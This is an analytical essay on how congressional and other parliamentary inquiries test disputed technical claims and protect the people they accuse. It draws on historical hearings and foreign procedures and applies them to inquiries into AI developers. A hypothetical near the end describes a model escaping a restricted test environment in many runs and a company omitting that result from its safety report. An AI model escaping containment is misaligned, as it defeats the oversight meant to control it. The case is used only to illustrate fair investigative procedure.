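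Existing research gives committees some help in deciding whom to name. Members' criticism moved companies' share prices by a small fraction of 1%, while in several experiments people still thought less of an accused person after he had been cleared. These measures can't be compared directly, but a large company can publish its records and wait for coverage to fade, whereas a manager named by a senator on television may not have access to the records that would clear her. If a committee wants to know who approved the restart of OpenAI's tests in July, it can ask for the name in a closed session and direct its public questions to the company.

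## How did earlier hearings on disputed technical claims turn out?

Four US inquiries into disputed technical claims can be checked against much better evidence that came out later. Members of Congress examined the contraceptive pill in 1970, a biologist's notebooks starting in 1988, the cigarette companies in 1994 and Toyota's cars in 2010. The main complaint about the pill was right, and so was the suspicion that cigarette companies knew more than they admitted. The charge against the biologist failed on appeal. Investigators found no support for the main theory about Toyota, but the company later admitted misleading the public about something else.

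Four cases picked this way can't be used to estimate how often hearings get technical claims wrong. They are famous because of what happened afterwards, and hardly anyone remembers an uneventful hearing that got the facts right or a mistaken one that nobody went back to check.

### The contraceptive pill

In January 1970, Senator Gaylord Nelson opened hearings on whether the about nine million American women taking the birth control pill knew enough about its dangers. Journalists had alleged that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had approved the pill on far too little evidence.

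Scientists had already established the pill's most serious danger, blood clots. *Women's Trials* (Junod and Marks, 2002) traces the first warning to a British doctor who reported a death in 1961. In January 1962 the FDA's reviewer was inclined to agree with the manufacturer, Searle, that the early American deaths were a coincidence. By November a colleague had concluded that the pill was a cause. Neither could prove their view, because nobody knew how often healthy young women got clots without taking the pill. British researchers settled the question with statistical studies from 1967 onwards. They estimated that one user in 2,000 had a clot that needed hospital treatment, and that clots killed one in 67,000 users under 34 and one in 25,000 over 35.

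The hearings therefore publicised a finding that specialists already knew. This was still worth doing, because two-thirds of the women in a 1970 Gallup poll said their doctors had never warned them of any risks, according to PBS's *The Pill and the Doctor/Patient Relationship*.

Nelson's choice of witnesses was lopsided. In the first week, critics of the pill outnumbered its defenders by seven to one, as Time's *The Pill on Trial* reported, and he had not called John Rock, one of the doctors who developed it. His first witness, Hugh Davis, specialised in intrauterine devices, which compete with the pill, and had helped to invent one that was not yet on the market. (Davis also co-invented the Dalkon Shield, which its manufacturer stopped selling in 1974 after reports of infections and deaths.)

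Davis argued that the pill's hormones had caused breast cancer in at least five animal species, and that everything known to cause cancer in people also causes it in animals. But that does not mean everything that causes cancer in animals also causes it in people. Only two senators were present, and neither noticed the mistake.

No patients testified. When women in the audience began asking questions, Nelson called a recess and had the police clear the room, according to the *Michigan Daily* page by Hirschman and Stiller. *The Birth of Conspiracy* (1970), an article in the radical newspaper *Fifth Estate*, complained that Nelson had promised "top priority" to any drug company that wanted to testify while refusing the women's request. The complaint had some merit. Users could not have measured the risk of clots, but they were the best witnesses to what their doctors had told them, which was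 the subject of the hearings.

Fifth Estate also reports a Gallup poll for *Newsweek*, in which 87% of the women polled had heard of the hearings and 18% had recently stopped taking the pill. Only a third of those who stopped, or about 6% of the sample, did so because of the hearings. Among current users, 23% were seriously thinking of stopping. An exhibit by Women and Social Movements, an online history project, says the fall in pill use lasted about three months. That estimate deserves some caution, because the exhibit also says that 87% of women watched the hearings, when the poll found that 87% had heard of them.

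Some of the women who stopped taking the pill must have become pregnant without meaning to, and people spoke of "Nelson babies". Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, so an accurate warning about the pill could still do harm if it didn't compare the two risks.

In June 1970 the FDA required manufacturers to include a patient leaflet with contraceptive pills, despite opposition from industry and organised medicine, according to the agency's caption to *Patient Package Insert for Oral Contraceptives*. But women still had to ask their doctors for the detailed information in 1976, when the government proposed that pharmacists give every user a full brochure, according to NZPA's *U.S. warning on the pill*. Manufacturers also reduced the hormone doses over the years.

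One error from the period lasted much longer. The journalist Morton Mintz had reported that Searle tested the pill on only 132 women before its approval, but that was the number who had taken it continuously for a year or more. Searle had given the FDA detailed data on 897 women who had taken the same dose for various periods. At the time, the FDA kept its approval files closed even to Congress and did not discuss the original approval at the hearings, so nobody there could correct the number. Junod and Marks published the full breakdown from the FDA's archives 32 years later.

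The figure of 132 long-term users still mattered, because rare or slow side effects are hard to detect in so few people. Even 897 women were too few to reveal a side effect that put one woman in 2,000 in hospital.

By 1985 the public was overestimating the pill's risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Birth Control Pill Risk Highly Overestimated* describes a poll in which 76% of women thought the risks were substantial and 31% named cancer as the most serious. The college of obstetricians that released the poll said the belief about cancer was wrong. Nobody can say how much of the overestimate was due to witnesses like Davis, because there had been 15 years of other news about the pill.

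### A biologist's notebooks

In 1986 the journal *Cell* published a paper on the antibodies of mice that had received a gene from another strain. Its authors included Thereza Imanishi-Kari, who ran a laboratory at MIT, and David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate. Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found 17 notebook pages that seemed to contradict the paper. At first she did not think the paper was fraudulent. Scientists at Tufts University and MIT looked into her complaint and found no misconduct. In January 1989 a panel for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, found serious errors but no fraud.

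A House subcommittee under John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, was not satisfied and held hearings in April 1988 and May 1989. It did not invite the paper's authors to the first, but Baltimore and Imanishi-Kari testified at the second. The subcommittee subpoenaed the laboratory data and asked the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeit money, to examine the notebooks. The agents compared inks, paper and the printed tapes from laboratory counters to work out when Imanishi-Kari had made each page, and they concluded that some pages were not what they appeared to be. The NIH reopened its investigation in the same month as the second hearing.

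Federal prosecutors declined to bring a case. But in October 1994 the Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded health research, found that Imanishi-Kari had deliberately fabricated and falsified data. It proposed to bar her from federal grants for ten years.

Imanishi-Kari appealed, and a three-member panel of the Departmental Appeals Board, which included an independent scientist, heard evidence for 28 days. In June 1996, eight years after the first congressional hearing, the panel rejected every charge. Its decision, *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), explains in detail why the forensic evidence failed.

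The Secret Service had assumed that the main notebook was a chronological record, written as the experiments happened, but Imanishi-Kari had organised the data over several months and put them into a notebook much later. The mistake apparently began when the subcommittee asked whether the notebooks were "created contemporaneously" with the experiments. Her lawyer said yes, but added that he had trouble interpreting the word and that all the handwritten entries came after the experiment in question. The examiners took the yes at face value and treated out-of-order pages as suspicious.

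The statistical evidence had a similar weakness. The Office of Research Integrity's analysts looked for number patterns that should not occur in genuine data, but they could not show that their assumptions about randomness held for these experiments. One of the office's two statistical experts said he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone.

A forger would also have had little reason to invent much of the disputed data, since most of it never appeared in the paper and some of it was bizarre or made the results look worse. The panel still called the paper "rife with errors" and accepted that no hearing could completely rule out improper conduct. It decided that the Office of Research Integrity had not shown that fraud was more likely than not.

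The appeal was Imanishi-Kari's first chance to cross-examine the witnesses against her. She had long offered to let investigators repeat the experiments in her laboratory, but as far as the panel knew, nobody had accepted. Repeating them would have shown whether the science was right, which counting ink marks could not do, though even a successful repeat would not have proved that the old entries were genuine.

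*Multiple Investigations* reports that Tufts made her an associate professor after the ruling. Baltimore had already resigned under pressure as president of Rockefeller University, although nobody had accused him of wrongdoing, according to MIT News. Dingell's subcommittee was not solely responsible for what happened, since an executive agency made the finding, but the subcommittee had commissioned the forensic work on which the finding was largely based.

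### The tobacco executives

On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1988 that it was, so the science was not much in doubt. Members wanted to know what the companies had learned from their own research and whether they had hidden it.

The chair, Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, ran a confrontational hearing. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the executives, under pressure from several members, agreed to hand over their animal research, internal memos and other data. When James Johnston of RJR refused to provide trade secrets, he faced the threat of a subpoena. One executive said he was "appalled by the conduct of the hearing", and another called it "theater bordering on circus". They had some reason to dislike how members treated them,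 but they had a full opportunity to answer the charge, and they denied it even though it was true.

The decisive evidence came from secret industry documents leaked less than a month after the hearing, which showed that the industry had known the truth for decades, according to Nautilus. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag* reported that documents from Brown & Williamson and its parent company suggested top executives had known by the early 1960s that nicotine was addictive. Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

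That memo was strong evidence about Brown & Williamson, but much weaker about what the head of a rival company believed 31 years later. The executives had also testified about their beliefs, which made perjury hard to prove. The Justice Department investigated but charged none of the seven.

In January 1998 several tobacco chief executives conceded to the House Commerce Committee that nicotine is addictive or that smoking causes disease. That spring the committee published about 39,000 industry documents it had subpoenaed. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades and ordered them to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, more than 23 years after the 1994 hearing.

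The hearing did not establish what the executives knew, but their sworn denials made the leaked documents more damaging, because anyone could compare a company's private view with its public one. Without the denials, the 1963 memo would have been just an embarrassing old letter. *Tobacco Under Oath*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, later compared the industry's private and public statements about addiction and marketing to children line by line.

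### Toyota's electronics

By early 2010, Toyota had recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Some drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither fault seemed to explain. In these cars, the pedal sent an electronic signal to a computer, which opened the throttle. Critics therefore suspected that a fault in the circuits or software could make a car speed up by itself.

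Three congressional committees held hearings in February and March. David Gilbert, who taught automotive technology at Southern Illinois University, testified that he had created a fault in a Toyota's wiring that made the engine race without the computer recording an error. Toyota's consultants replied in March that the same rewiring had the same effect on other manufacturers' cars and that such damage was very unlikely on the road. Gilbert had shown that someone could produce the fault deliberately, but not that it had ever happened to a driver.

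Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, apologised in person but said he was confident that the electronic throttle was sound. The committees had also obtained an internal presentation in which Toyota listed a limited recall that had saved it $100 million as one of its "wins". The presentation did not cover electronics, but it was a good reason to examine how the company handled known defects.

Congress then asked for an independent study, which was the most useful technical result of the hearings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) brought in NASA engineers, who spent ten months examining Toyota's circuits and more than 280,000 lines of its software. They also exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation to see if it would trigger a fault. Thomas (2011), in *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas*, reported that the only known causes were the mechanical defects Toyota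 had already recalled cars to fix. NHTSA also thought that some drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood claimed more than NASA's engineers had. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying that the verdict was in and that the unintended acceleration in Toyotas had no "electronic-based cause". The engineers had said only that they found no evidence of one. Their report, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), cautioned that no realistic amount of testing could prove such a complicated system free of faults.

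Some critics rejected the result. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to see how it had reached its conclusions. The consultancy had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, and its founder had testified against the company in 2010, but the complaint was fair because other engineers could not check the result without the data behind it. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert testified about defects in the software. That verdict covered only one crash and was not a scientific test. The electronic theory is probably wrong for most of the complaints, but nobody has disproved it for every one.

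In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case over its statements about the floor mats and sticking pedals. It admitted that it had assured the public it had dealt with the "root cause" even though it knew other models had the floor-mat problem and had found that some pedals could stick. It had also given Congress and NHTSA a misleading timeline, which implied that it had discovered the pedal problem in American cars in October 2009, although its staff had reproduced the fault by September.

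Congress was therefore right to distrust Toyota, but the suspected electronic defect was a poor reason. It took a year to get a good answer about the electronics and four years to learn that the company had misled Congress about the pedals. Members could have written better rules for cars without either answer. When it released the results in 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation said it was considering new requirements for brakes that override the accelerator, even though its engineers had found no electronic defect.

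### Documents, tests, replies and corrections

| Inquiry | Access to documents | Independent testing | Chance to reply | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pill, 1970 | FDA approval files closed to Congress | British studies, published before the hearings | Open to manufacturers, but not to patients who asked to testify | Patient leaflet within five months, but the figure of 132 women survived for decades |
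| The notebooks, from 1988 | Subpoenaed within two months | Tests of ink and paper, but nobody repeated the experiments | Authors absent at first, and no cross-examination until 1995 | Finding reversed eight years after the first hearing |
| Tobacco, 1994 | Some promised under pressure, but the decisive papers leaked | Decades of research on smoking | Full, since the accused were the witnesses | Several companies' concessions after four years, court-ordered statements after 23 |
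| Toyota, 2010 | Some internal papers, and software for NASA | NASA and NHTSA, over ten months | Toyota's president testified, and its consultants answered Gilbert | One year for the electronics, four for the misleading statements |

Dingell's subcommittee obtained the central documents sooner than the others did, but the allegation it pursued was the most clearly overturned. The Secret Service could examine ink but didn't know how an immunology laboratory kept its records. Investigators could make a similar mistake with an AI developer's logs. For example, they might treat a security alert sent the night before a breach as damning because they don't know that the same system sends 400 false alerts a week.

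The most useful tests came from people who understood the technology and did not depend on the accused company for their results. British epidemiologists could count blood clots without Searle's help. NASA needed Toyota's software, but it could also test ordinary cars, including some whose owners had complained.

Giving people a chance to reply helped when someone could test their answers. Imanishi-Kari's explanation of her notebooks became persuasive once a panel compared it with the evidence and let her question the examiners. The tobacco executives could also reply, but nobody at the hearing could check their answers against the documents.

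The decisive corrections came from an appeals panel, prosecutors, a court and two historians, mostly years later, and none came from the committee that had held the hearing. The pill leaflet came much sooner because the FDA could require it without first deciding who was to blame.

An AI inquiry would be harder, partly because the technology changes faster. Even the ten-month Toyota study would be slow for a developer that replaces its main model several times a year.

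Fewer parties also hold the evidence in the Hugging Face breach than in the Toyota and Searle cases. If Toyota had refused to cooperate, investigators could still have bought a Camry, and if Searle had refused, hospitals would still have had patients with clots. But nobody can rerun the main model involved in the breach without OpenAI's permission or a legal order.

Imanishi-Kari had to reconstruct from memory how she had assembled a notebook years before, and even the Secret Service's ink records were incomplete by the time of the appeal. AI evidence could be better in this respect because computers can record the time of every action an agent takes, which would avoid much of the argument over dates. But companies delete logs and retire models, so a committee that expects to need them should ask the developer to preserve both as soon as it hears of an incident.

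## What protects those accused in a hearing, and does it work?

Most of the protection for people accused in a hearing comes from rules that legislatures make for their own committees, and the committee usually decides whether to apply them. American courts almost never intervene before a hearing and rarely offer a remedy afterwards. An AI executive accused by a congressional committee today would have no right to question anyone. Thereza Imanishi-Kari waited seven years after the first congressional hearing on her work to question the witnesses against her, and it was an appeals board, not Congress, that let her do so.

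### Why courts rarely help

In 1954 John Watkins, a trade union organiser, answered a House committee's questions about his own links with the Communist Party but refused to name people he believed had left it. A court convicted him of contempt, but in 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and said there was "no congressional power to expose for the sake of exposure".

The protection against exposure for its own sake is weaker than it sounds. Watkins won on a narrower point, the unclear relevance of the committee's questions. In the same opinion, the justices declined to test committee members' motives, and without doing so it is hard to show that a committee wants exposure for its own sake.

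Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a six-month sentence for Lloyd Barenblatt, a former college instructor who had refused to tell the same committee whether he was a Communist. It ruled, by five votes to four, that if Congress is acting within its powers, judges cannot intervene because of the motives behind an inquiry. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffee houses for soldiers opposed to the Vietnam War. The group sued the senators, arguing that they wanted to scare off its donors. It lost because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, the source of legislative privilege in Congress, protects members from lawsuits over legislative acts. *Legislative Immunity* (Sivret, 2022), a paper for Vermont's legislature, lists official investigations and subpoenas among the protected acts.

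A developer could therefore fail to stop a hearing on a subject Congress can legislate on, even with an email in which the committee's staff looked forward to embarrassing the developer.

Courts also do not require a committee to follow trial procedures. The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hannah v. Larche* (1960). The federal Commission on Civil Rights had planned a hearing on complaints that voting registrars in Louisiana had kept Black citizens off the rolls. It would not tell the registrars who had complained or let them cross-examine witnesses. The Court allowed this because the commission only investigated and found facts, and could not punish anyone. It also worried that investigations would stall if everyone they might affect could question every witness. The commission had good reason to keep the complainants' names secret, since they could expect retaliation. An engineer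 who reports her employer may need the same protection.

In *Jenkins v. McKeithen* (1969), the Court was less lenient toward a Louisiana commission set up to investigate crimes in labour relations and publicly name the people it thought had committed them. The leading opinion compared this to an official judgment of guilt and held that the accused must be able to cross-examine witnesses. A congressional committee that announced that a particular manager had committed a crime would be acting much like the Louisiana commission. But a committee can nearly always say that it is gathering information for a law, which makes it more like the Commission on Civil Rights. The Speech or Debate Clause would also protect its members from being sued.

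In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process does not protect reputation alone. Police in Louisville had sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" with a photograph of Edward Davis, who had not been convicted of shoplifting. For a due process claim, the government must also have taken away something else, such as a legal right. If a developer lost customers because of a committee's false accusation, it would probably have no constitutional claim. It would have a better one if an agency relied on the accusation to bar it from government contracts without a hearing.

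### Suing over a senator's letter

A senator can call a company dishonest at a hearing without risking a defamation suit, but this privilege has limits. Senator William Proxmire gave one of his "Golden Fleece" awards for wasteful public spending over Ronald Hutchinson's research into animal behaviour. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*, he followed a Senate speech with news releases and newsletters. Hutchinson sued, and in 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover the releases or newsletters, though it would have covered the speech. Proxmire later settled for $10,000 and an apology.

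Senators Hawley and Blumenthal both wrote to OpenAI in September 2026, and letters of this kind usually also go online. If such a letter contained a false statement of fact, the company could not sue a senator for reading it aloud at a hearing. Sending it to the company is probably protected too, because courts have also protected fact-finding for legislative purposes. Posting the letter online with a press release is much more like Proxmire's newsletter, which the Supreme Court held was not protected.

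A suit over the website copy would still probably fail. A 1988 law generally makes the United States the defendant in place of a federal employee who was acting within the scope of the job, and nobody can sue the United States for libel. Courts have applied the law to members of Congress who spoke to reporters or posted on social media. A well-known company would also have to prove that the senator knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. And a judge might treat a word like "reckless" as opinion.

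There is a good case for this immunity. Without it, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could threaten to sue any member who repeated a whistleblower's claim, and few members could afford to defend themselves in court, even if the claim were true. But the immunity also means the accused depend almost entirely on the committee's fairness.

### The rules of the House and Senate

In 1955, the year after Senator Joseph McCarthy's televised hearings on the Army, the House adopted a Code of Fair Procedures. If a committee decided that evidence might "defame, degrade, or incriminate" someone, it had to take that evidence in closed session, offer the person a chance to testify, and consider any request they made to call other witnesses. In the debate, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 4*, Clarence Brown of Ohio gave the example of one man calling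 another a thief. The committee would first find out in private whether the charge had any basis, and could then hold as many open sessions as it liked.

Kenneth Keating of New York pointed out that a committee might have to hear the evidence to decide whether it was defamatory, and by then the harm would be done. He also feared that members would question a witness in secret and then "pick and choose" the most damaging answers to use in public. The early release of takeaways from Jensen Huang's interview was a mild version of this.

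The rule soon proved weak. In 1966 the House Committee on Un-American Activities asked the House to hold three people in contempt, including Jeremiah Stamler, a heart disease researcher. Representative Sidney Yates objected each time that the committee should have heard them in private. The Speaker overruled all three objections, mainly because the committee, not the witness, decides whether evidence is defamatory.

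Three years earlier, a witness, Edward Yellin, had won in the Supreme Court because the same committee ignored its own rule on closed sessions. But to win, he had to refuse to testify, risk prison, and appeal his conviction. The 1955 rule was meant mainly for people whom a witness accuses in their absence. They cannot use Yellin's defence, because nobody has asked them a question they could refuse to answer.

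The modern version, clause 2(k) of House Rule XI, leans more towards privacy. If a committee member says that testimony may defame someone, as few as two members can be enough to move it into closed session. According to Co-Equal, a group that advises congressional staff, the committee can hear the testimony in public despite the objection only if a majority of its members are present and it decides that the testimony will not defame anyone. Witnesses can object only to testimony that would harm themselves, so an accused company with no witness at the hearing has to find a member willing to object for it. No one seems to count how often members do this.

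Other House rules help the accused a little. Witnesses may bring a lawyer, but only to advise them on their constitutional rights, so the lawyer cannot question other witnesses. The committee can accept a written, sworn statement for the record. The minority may call witnesses on one day of a hearing, which can help the accused if the minority is sympathetic. This would have been of limited use to OpenAI in September 2026, when members of both parties were attacking the company. Many committees also add their own rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains.

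Senate Rule XXVI allows, but does not require, a committee to close a session by recorded vote if the evidence would accuse an individual of misconduct or damage their professional standing. The word "individual" applies more clearly to a manager than to a company. The rule also normally requires a week's notice of a hearing, but to the public, not specifically to the accused. OpenAI said it had five days' notice of Hawley's hearing, which would not in itself have broken the rule.

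Some Senate committees promise the accused more protection. The rules of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, which Hawley's subcommittee belongs to, have for years included a section on "impugned persons". Anyone who thinks a hearing has damaged their reputation can file a sworn statement, ask to testify, and submit questions for the committee to put to other witnesses. This is close to a right of reply, although the committee can turn down the questions. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI tried to use these rules after the September hearing.

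### British warning letters

Britain has a stronger protection, but it applies to public inquiries and regulators' reports, not to parliamentary committees. Before publishing a report, the inquiry or regulator sends a warning letter to each person criticised in it and considers their response. The process is called Maxwellisation after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the early 1970s over criticism in a public report, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Maxwellisation review and guidelines published* (2016).

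By 2016 many politicians thought that these letters took too long. They had added 14 months to a report on the failure of the bank HBOS, and the Treasury Committee's *Maxwellisation inquiry* describes how the committee commissioned the barrister Andrew Green to review the process. Green told the committee in *Oral evidence* (2018) that the law requires one fair opportunity to respond to criticism before publication, so an investigator who has already put the criticism to someone in an interview does not need to send a letter as well.

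The evidence Green collected was more favourable to the letters than their reputation suggests. Of the ten financial reports he looked at, only the one on HBOS had a disproportionate delay. In six of the ten, people had between one and three weeks to respond, and he thought 21 days would nearly always be enough. Of 12 report authors whose experience he described, ten found the process helpful, partly because it caught factual errors. He saw little sign that lawyers used it to water down criticism. However, these authors had a stake in the letters, which protect a report from legal challenge, and Green had written such a report himself.

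The HBOS report shows how the process goes wrong. The regulators received about 1,425 representations in the first round. Some of these led them to criticise new people or strengthen existing criticisms, so they had to hold a second round. Green suspected that the trouble had started much earlier, when investigators interviewed people without showing them enough of the documents. The regulators eventually released 71 documents to people who were already responding to a finished draft.

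Statutory inquiries must follow a stricter procedure for warning letters, set out in rules 13 to 15 of the Inquiry Rules 2006. Green reported that complying with rule 15 added about six months to Robert Francis's inquiry into deaths at Stafford Hospital. His review recommended scrapping all three rules, which the government had already refused to do, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Committee review of Maxwellisation*. In 2024 Sir John Saunders, who had led the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing, told a House of Lords committee that its predecessor's 2014 proposals, including one on warning letters, were still "pretty relevant", according to the UK Parliament transcript. But when the committee put proposals to ministers again, it left out the one on warning letters.

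The UK *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) put the average length of recently completed statutory inquiries at nearly five years. If Francis's six months were typical, warning letters would account for only about a tenth of that time.

In a Commons debate reproduced as Parallel Parliament's *Maxwellisation Process* (2016), one MP suggested doing without the warning letters by publishing each report as a formal return to Parliament. This would protect the author from defamation suits, but it would not help anyone the report wrongly criticised.

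### Replies in Australia and New Zealand

The Australian Senate's *Parliamentary privilege resolutions agreed to by the Senate on 25 February 1988* sets rules for the Senate's own committees. If a committee expects evidence that reflects badly on someone, it must consider hearing it in private. If the evidence turns out to be irrelevant, the committee must consider removing it from the transcript. Otherwise, it must show the person the evidence and give them a reasonable opportunity to respond.

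According to the Australian Senate's guide to its practice, the right to respond protects organisations as well as individuals, whether or not they are witnesses. The criticism must be fairly serious. Testimony that a developer had overlooked an alert would probably not qualify, because it describes poor performance, but testimony that its executives had lied about the alert would, because it alleges deception. The company could still respond even if it had already defended itself at length in the press.

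The committee decides what counts as a reasonable opportunity to respond, and a written response is usually enough. Someone who thought the opportunity inadequate could complain to the Senate, but not normally to a court. The Australian Senate's *Rights and responsibilities of witnesses before Senate committees* adds that witnesses cannot give evidence in private at hearings on government spending. Ordinary committees also do not have to show people critical findings before publishing a report. Only people before the Privileges Committee, which deals with contempt, have the right to see such findings first, and they can also question witnesses.

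This last gap matters because a report usually carries more weight than a witness. An Australian Senate committee received a complaint about its report's criticism of Karen Chester, a former deputy chair of the country's corporate regulator. The committee denied that the paragraphs were inaccurate, then published the complaint letter on its website next to its own response, according to ifa's *Defamatory missives*. A reader who had already downloaded the report would not have seen either document.

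The rules do little to deter witnesses from lying. Ducker and Westgate (2019) found in *The truth, the half truth and nothing like the truth* that both Australian chambers very rarely hold anyone to account for false or misleading evidence. The accused therefore have to rely on the committee to check claims before repeating them.

Australia also lets people whom senators criticise in the chamber ask to have a short response printed in the official record. The Privileges Committee decides on these requests without judging who is telling the truth. The Australian Senate's *Right-of-reply matters* reports that the committee recommended 45 responses between 1988 and 2005 and refused three. It dealt with 73% of the 45 within a month, and in one case published a response on the day it arrived. The committee did not receive the flood of vexatious requests that some senators had feared. Companies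 cannot formally apply, but the committee has let people reply on behalf of their institutions.

Recent cases were slower. The Senate Standing Committee of Privileges' *Person referred to in the Senate* (2025) came out about two months after Burchell Wilson asked to reply. The committee's 2026 report of the same title deals with Andrea Selvey, the chief executive of a local council, who complained about a senator's speech on 28 October 2025. Her response appeared in February 2026. In it, she repeats four of the senator's remarks and describes the harm they did, but offers no evidence against any of them.

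In Nyhan and Reifler's experiments on corrections, another explanation of the facts repaired much more damage than a denial did. A reply like Selvey's puts the accused's side on the record, which the committee believes is what most applicants want, but it probably does less to change what readers believe.

The lower house is stricter about who can reply. The Australian House of Representatives' *Citizen's right of reply* limits the procedure to individuals who are Australian citizens or residents, so neither an American developer nor its American chief executive could use it.

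New Zealand's parliamentary rules cover more stages of an inquiry. If an allegation may seriously damage someone's reputation, that person can see the evidence, respond to it, and ask the committee to hear other witnesses. The committee must also show them any seriously damaging findings before it reports, and consider their comments. A committee cannot investigate whether a named person committed a crime unless the House authorises it, and a member who has already publicly concluded that the person was guilty cannot take part. This rule would not have excluded Hawley, who called OpenAI reckless when he opened his inquiry, because he had not accused anyone of a crime.

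| Procedure | Does it cover companies? | Does it cover absent people? | Who enforces it? | Is its use documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House rule on defamatory testimony | Unclear ("any person") | Yes, if a member objects for them | The committee | Isolated cases only |
| US Senate rule on closed sessions | Written for individuals | Yes, if the committee chooses | The committee, by recorded vote | No known count |
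| UK warning letters, for inquiries and regulators | Yes | Yes | The inquiry, then the courts | Yes, in the 2016 review |
| Australian Senate rules on committee evidence | Yes | Yes | The committee, then the Senate | No known count |
| Australian Senate reply to speeches | Only through their staff | Yes | The Privileges Committee | 45 responses from 1988 to 2005 |
| New Zealand committee rules | Unclear ("person") | Yes | The committee, then the House | No known count |

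No study seems to have tested whether committees with these rules make fewer mistakes than committees without them. The best evidence that the rules improve accuracy comes from British authors, who told Green about the errors they had caught.

### A hidden test, step by step

Suppose a former employee tells a congressional committee that an AI developer hid a failed safety test. She says that in March a model kept escaping from a restricted test environment, and that her manager removed the result from the safety report the company published in April. Congress does not require most of the following steps, but a committee could adopt all of them without a new law.

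Staff first ask the witness what she saw and what she only heard from others. She ran the test, so she can describe the failure firsthand. A colleague told her about the manager's decision, so the committee also needs to hear from that colleague.

On day 3 the committee privately notifies the company of the allegation and asks it to preserve its records. The letter does not name the employee. But if only four people worked on the March test, the company could easily guess who had spoken, so the committee asks about every containment test from January to April.

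The same letter asks the company for the test results, the drafts of the report and the messages about both by day 17. Requesting documents takes much less evidence than making an accusation. If the company refuses, the committee can subpoena them. An engineer with no ties to the company reads the documents it receives.

The records show that the model escaped in 20 of 50 runs, or 40%, and that a fault had left the environment partly open in 12 of those 20. Excluding those 12 runs, the model escaped in 8 of 38, or about 21%. The company repaired the environment, repeated the test, and published only the second result, in which the model escaped in 2 of 50 runs, or 4%.

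The employee was right about the omission, and the company can fairly say that part of the first test was invalid. But the fault does not explain the other eight escapes. At a public hearing on day 3, she would have said that the company hid a 40% failure rate, its witness would have said that the test was broken, and members would have had no way to judge between the two accounts.

Between days 20 and 30, staff from both parties hold transcribed interviews with the manager and the colleague. The manager has her own lawyer, because the company may find it convenient to blame her. She gets the relevant documents several days before her interview, which avoids the mistake Green suspected in the HBOS inquiry. Both parties agree not to publish extracts before the full transcript. She says she believed the whole first test was invalid, and adds that her team had reworded the model's instructions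 before the second one.

On day 35 the committee sends separate warning letters to the company and the manager, giving each 21 days to reply. It proposes to criticize the company for publishing a 4% failure rate without disclosing an earlier rate of about 21%. The company answers that the public version of the model uses the new instructions, and the engineer confirms this from the records. The 4% is therefore the better figure for the product, so the committee drops a sentence suggesting that the company released a model that escapes a fifth of the time. It keeps the criticism of the omission because outsiders needed both results to judge how much the model's safety depends on a few lines of instructions.

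In its reply, the company also claims that the employee had a record of careless work. This is an allegation against her, so she sees it and gets the same chance to answer.

The chair opens the public hearing on day 65 by presenting the proposed criticism together with the company's answer. The committee invites the head of testing, who can explain the two results, and does not name the manager. It holds a closed session to hear the details of how the model escaped.

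The committee publishes its report on day 85, with the company's reply attached. It finds that the company left out a relevant result, but that the evidence does not establish an intention to deceive. The committee sends no second warning letters because everyone criticised has already had a fair chance to respond. If the hearing had produced a new criticism, the committee would have had to send another letter about it.

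Suppose an outside researcher later shows that the engineer misread the logs and that the fault affected all 20 escapes. The committee should put a correction at the top of the online report, explain how the mistake happened, and post the correction wherever it posted the criticism. Members who repeated the criticism on their own accounts should post the correction there too. Congress has no general rule that requires this, and a member who ignored the correction would face no penalty.

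### Do these steps favour rich companies?

A developer with a large legal department can use each of these steps more effectively than a former employee can. Once it has notice, it can publish its own version first. It can send hundreds of pages in reply, as happened with HBOS, or drag out the argument over documents until the Congress ends. Public pressure can also work better than a polite letter. In 1994, tobacco executives promised the committee internal research while members were confronting them on camera.

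Some of this is easy to limit. A committee can set a 21-day deadline and a maximum length for replies. Green suggested that an inquiry could provide a template and announce beforehand that it would ignore replies that did not use it. If a company misses a deadline for documents, the chair can say so in public, because the committee can prove the company missed it without proving the allegation. Such pressure is fair and is probably the kind most likely to produce documents.

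Separate warning letters, separate lawyers and a right to answer counter-accusations help a middle manager or a former employee much more than they help the developer. The richest companies need such protections least because they have other ways to answer. A middle manager's employer may forbid her to speak, and a former employee is also exposed once the company starts to criticise her.

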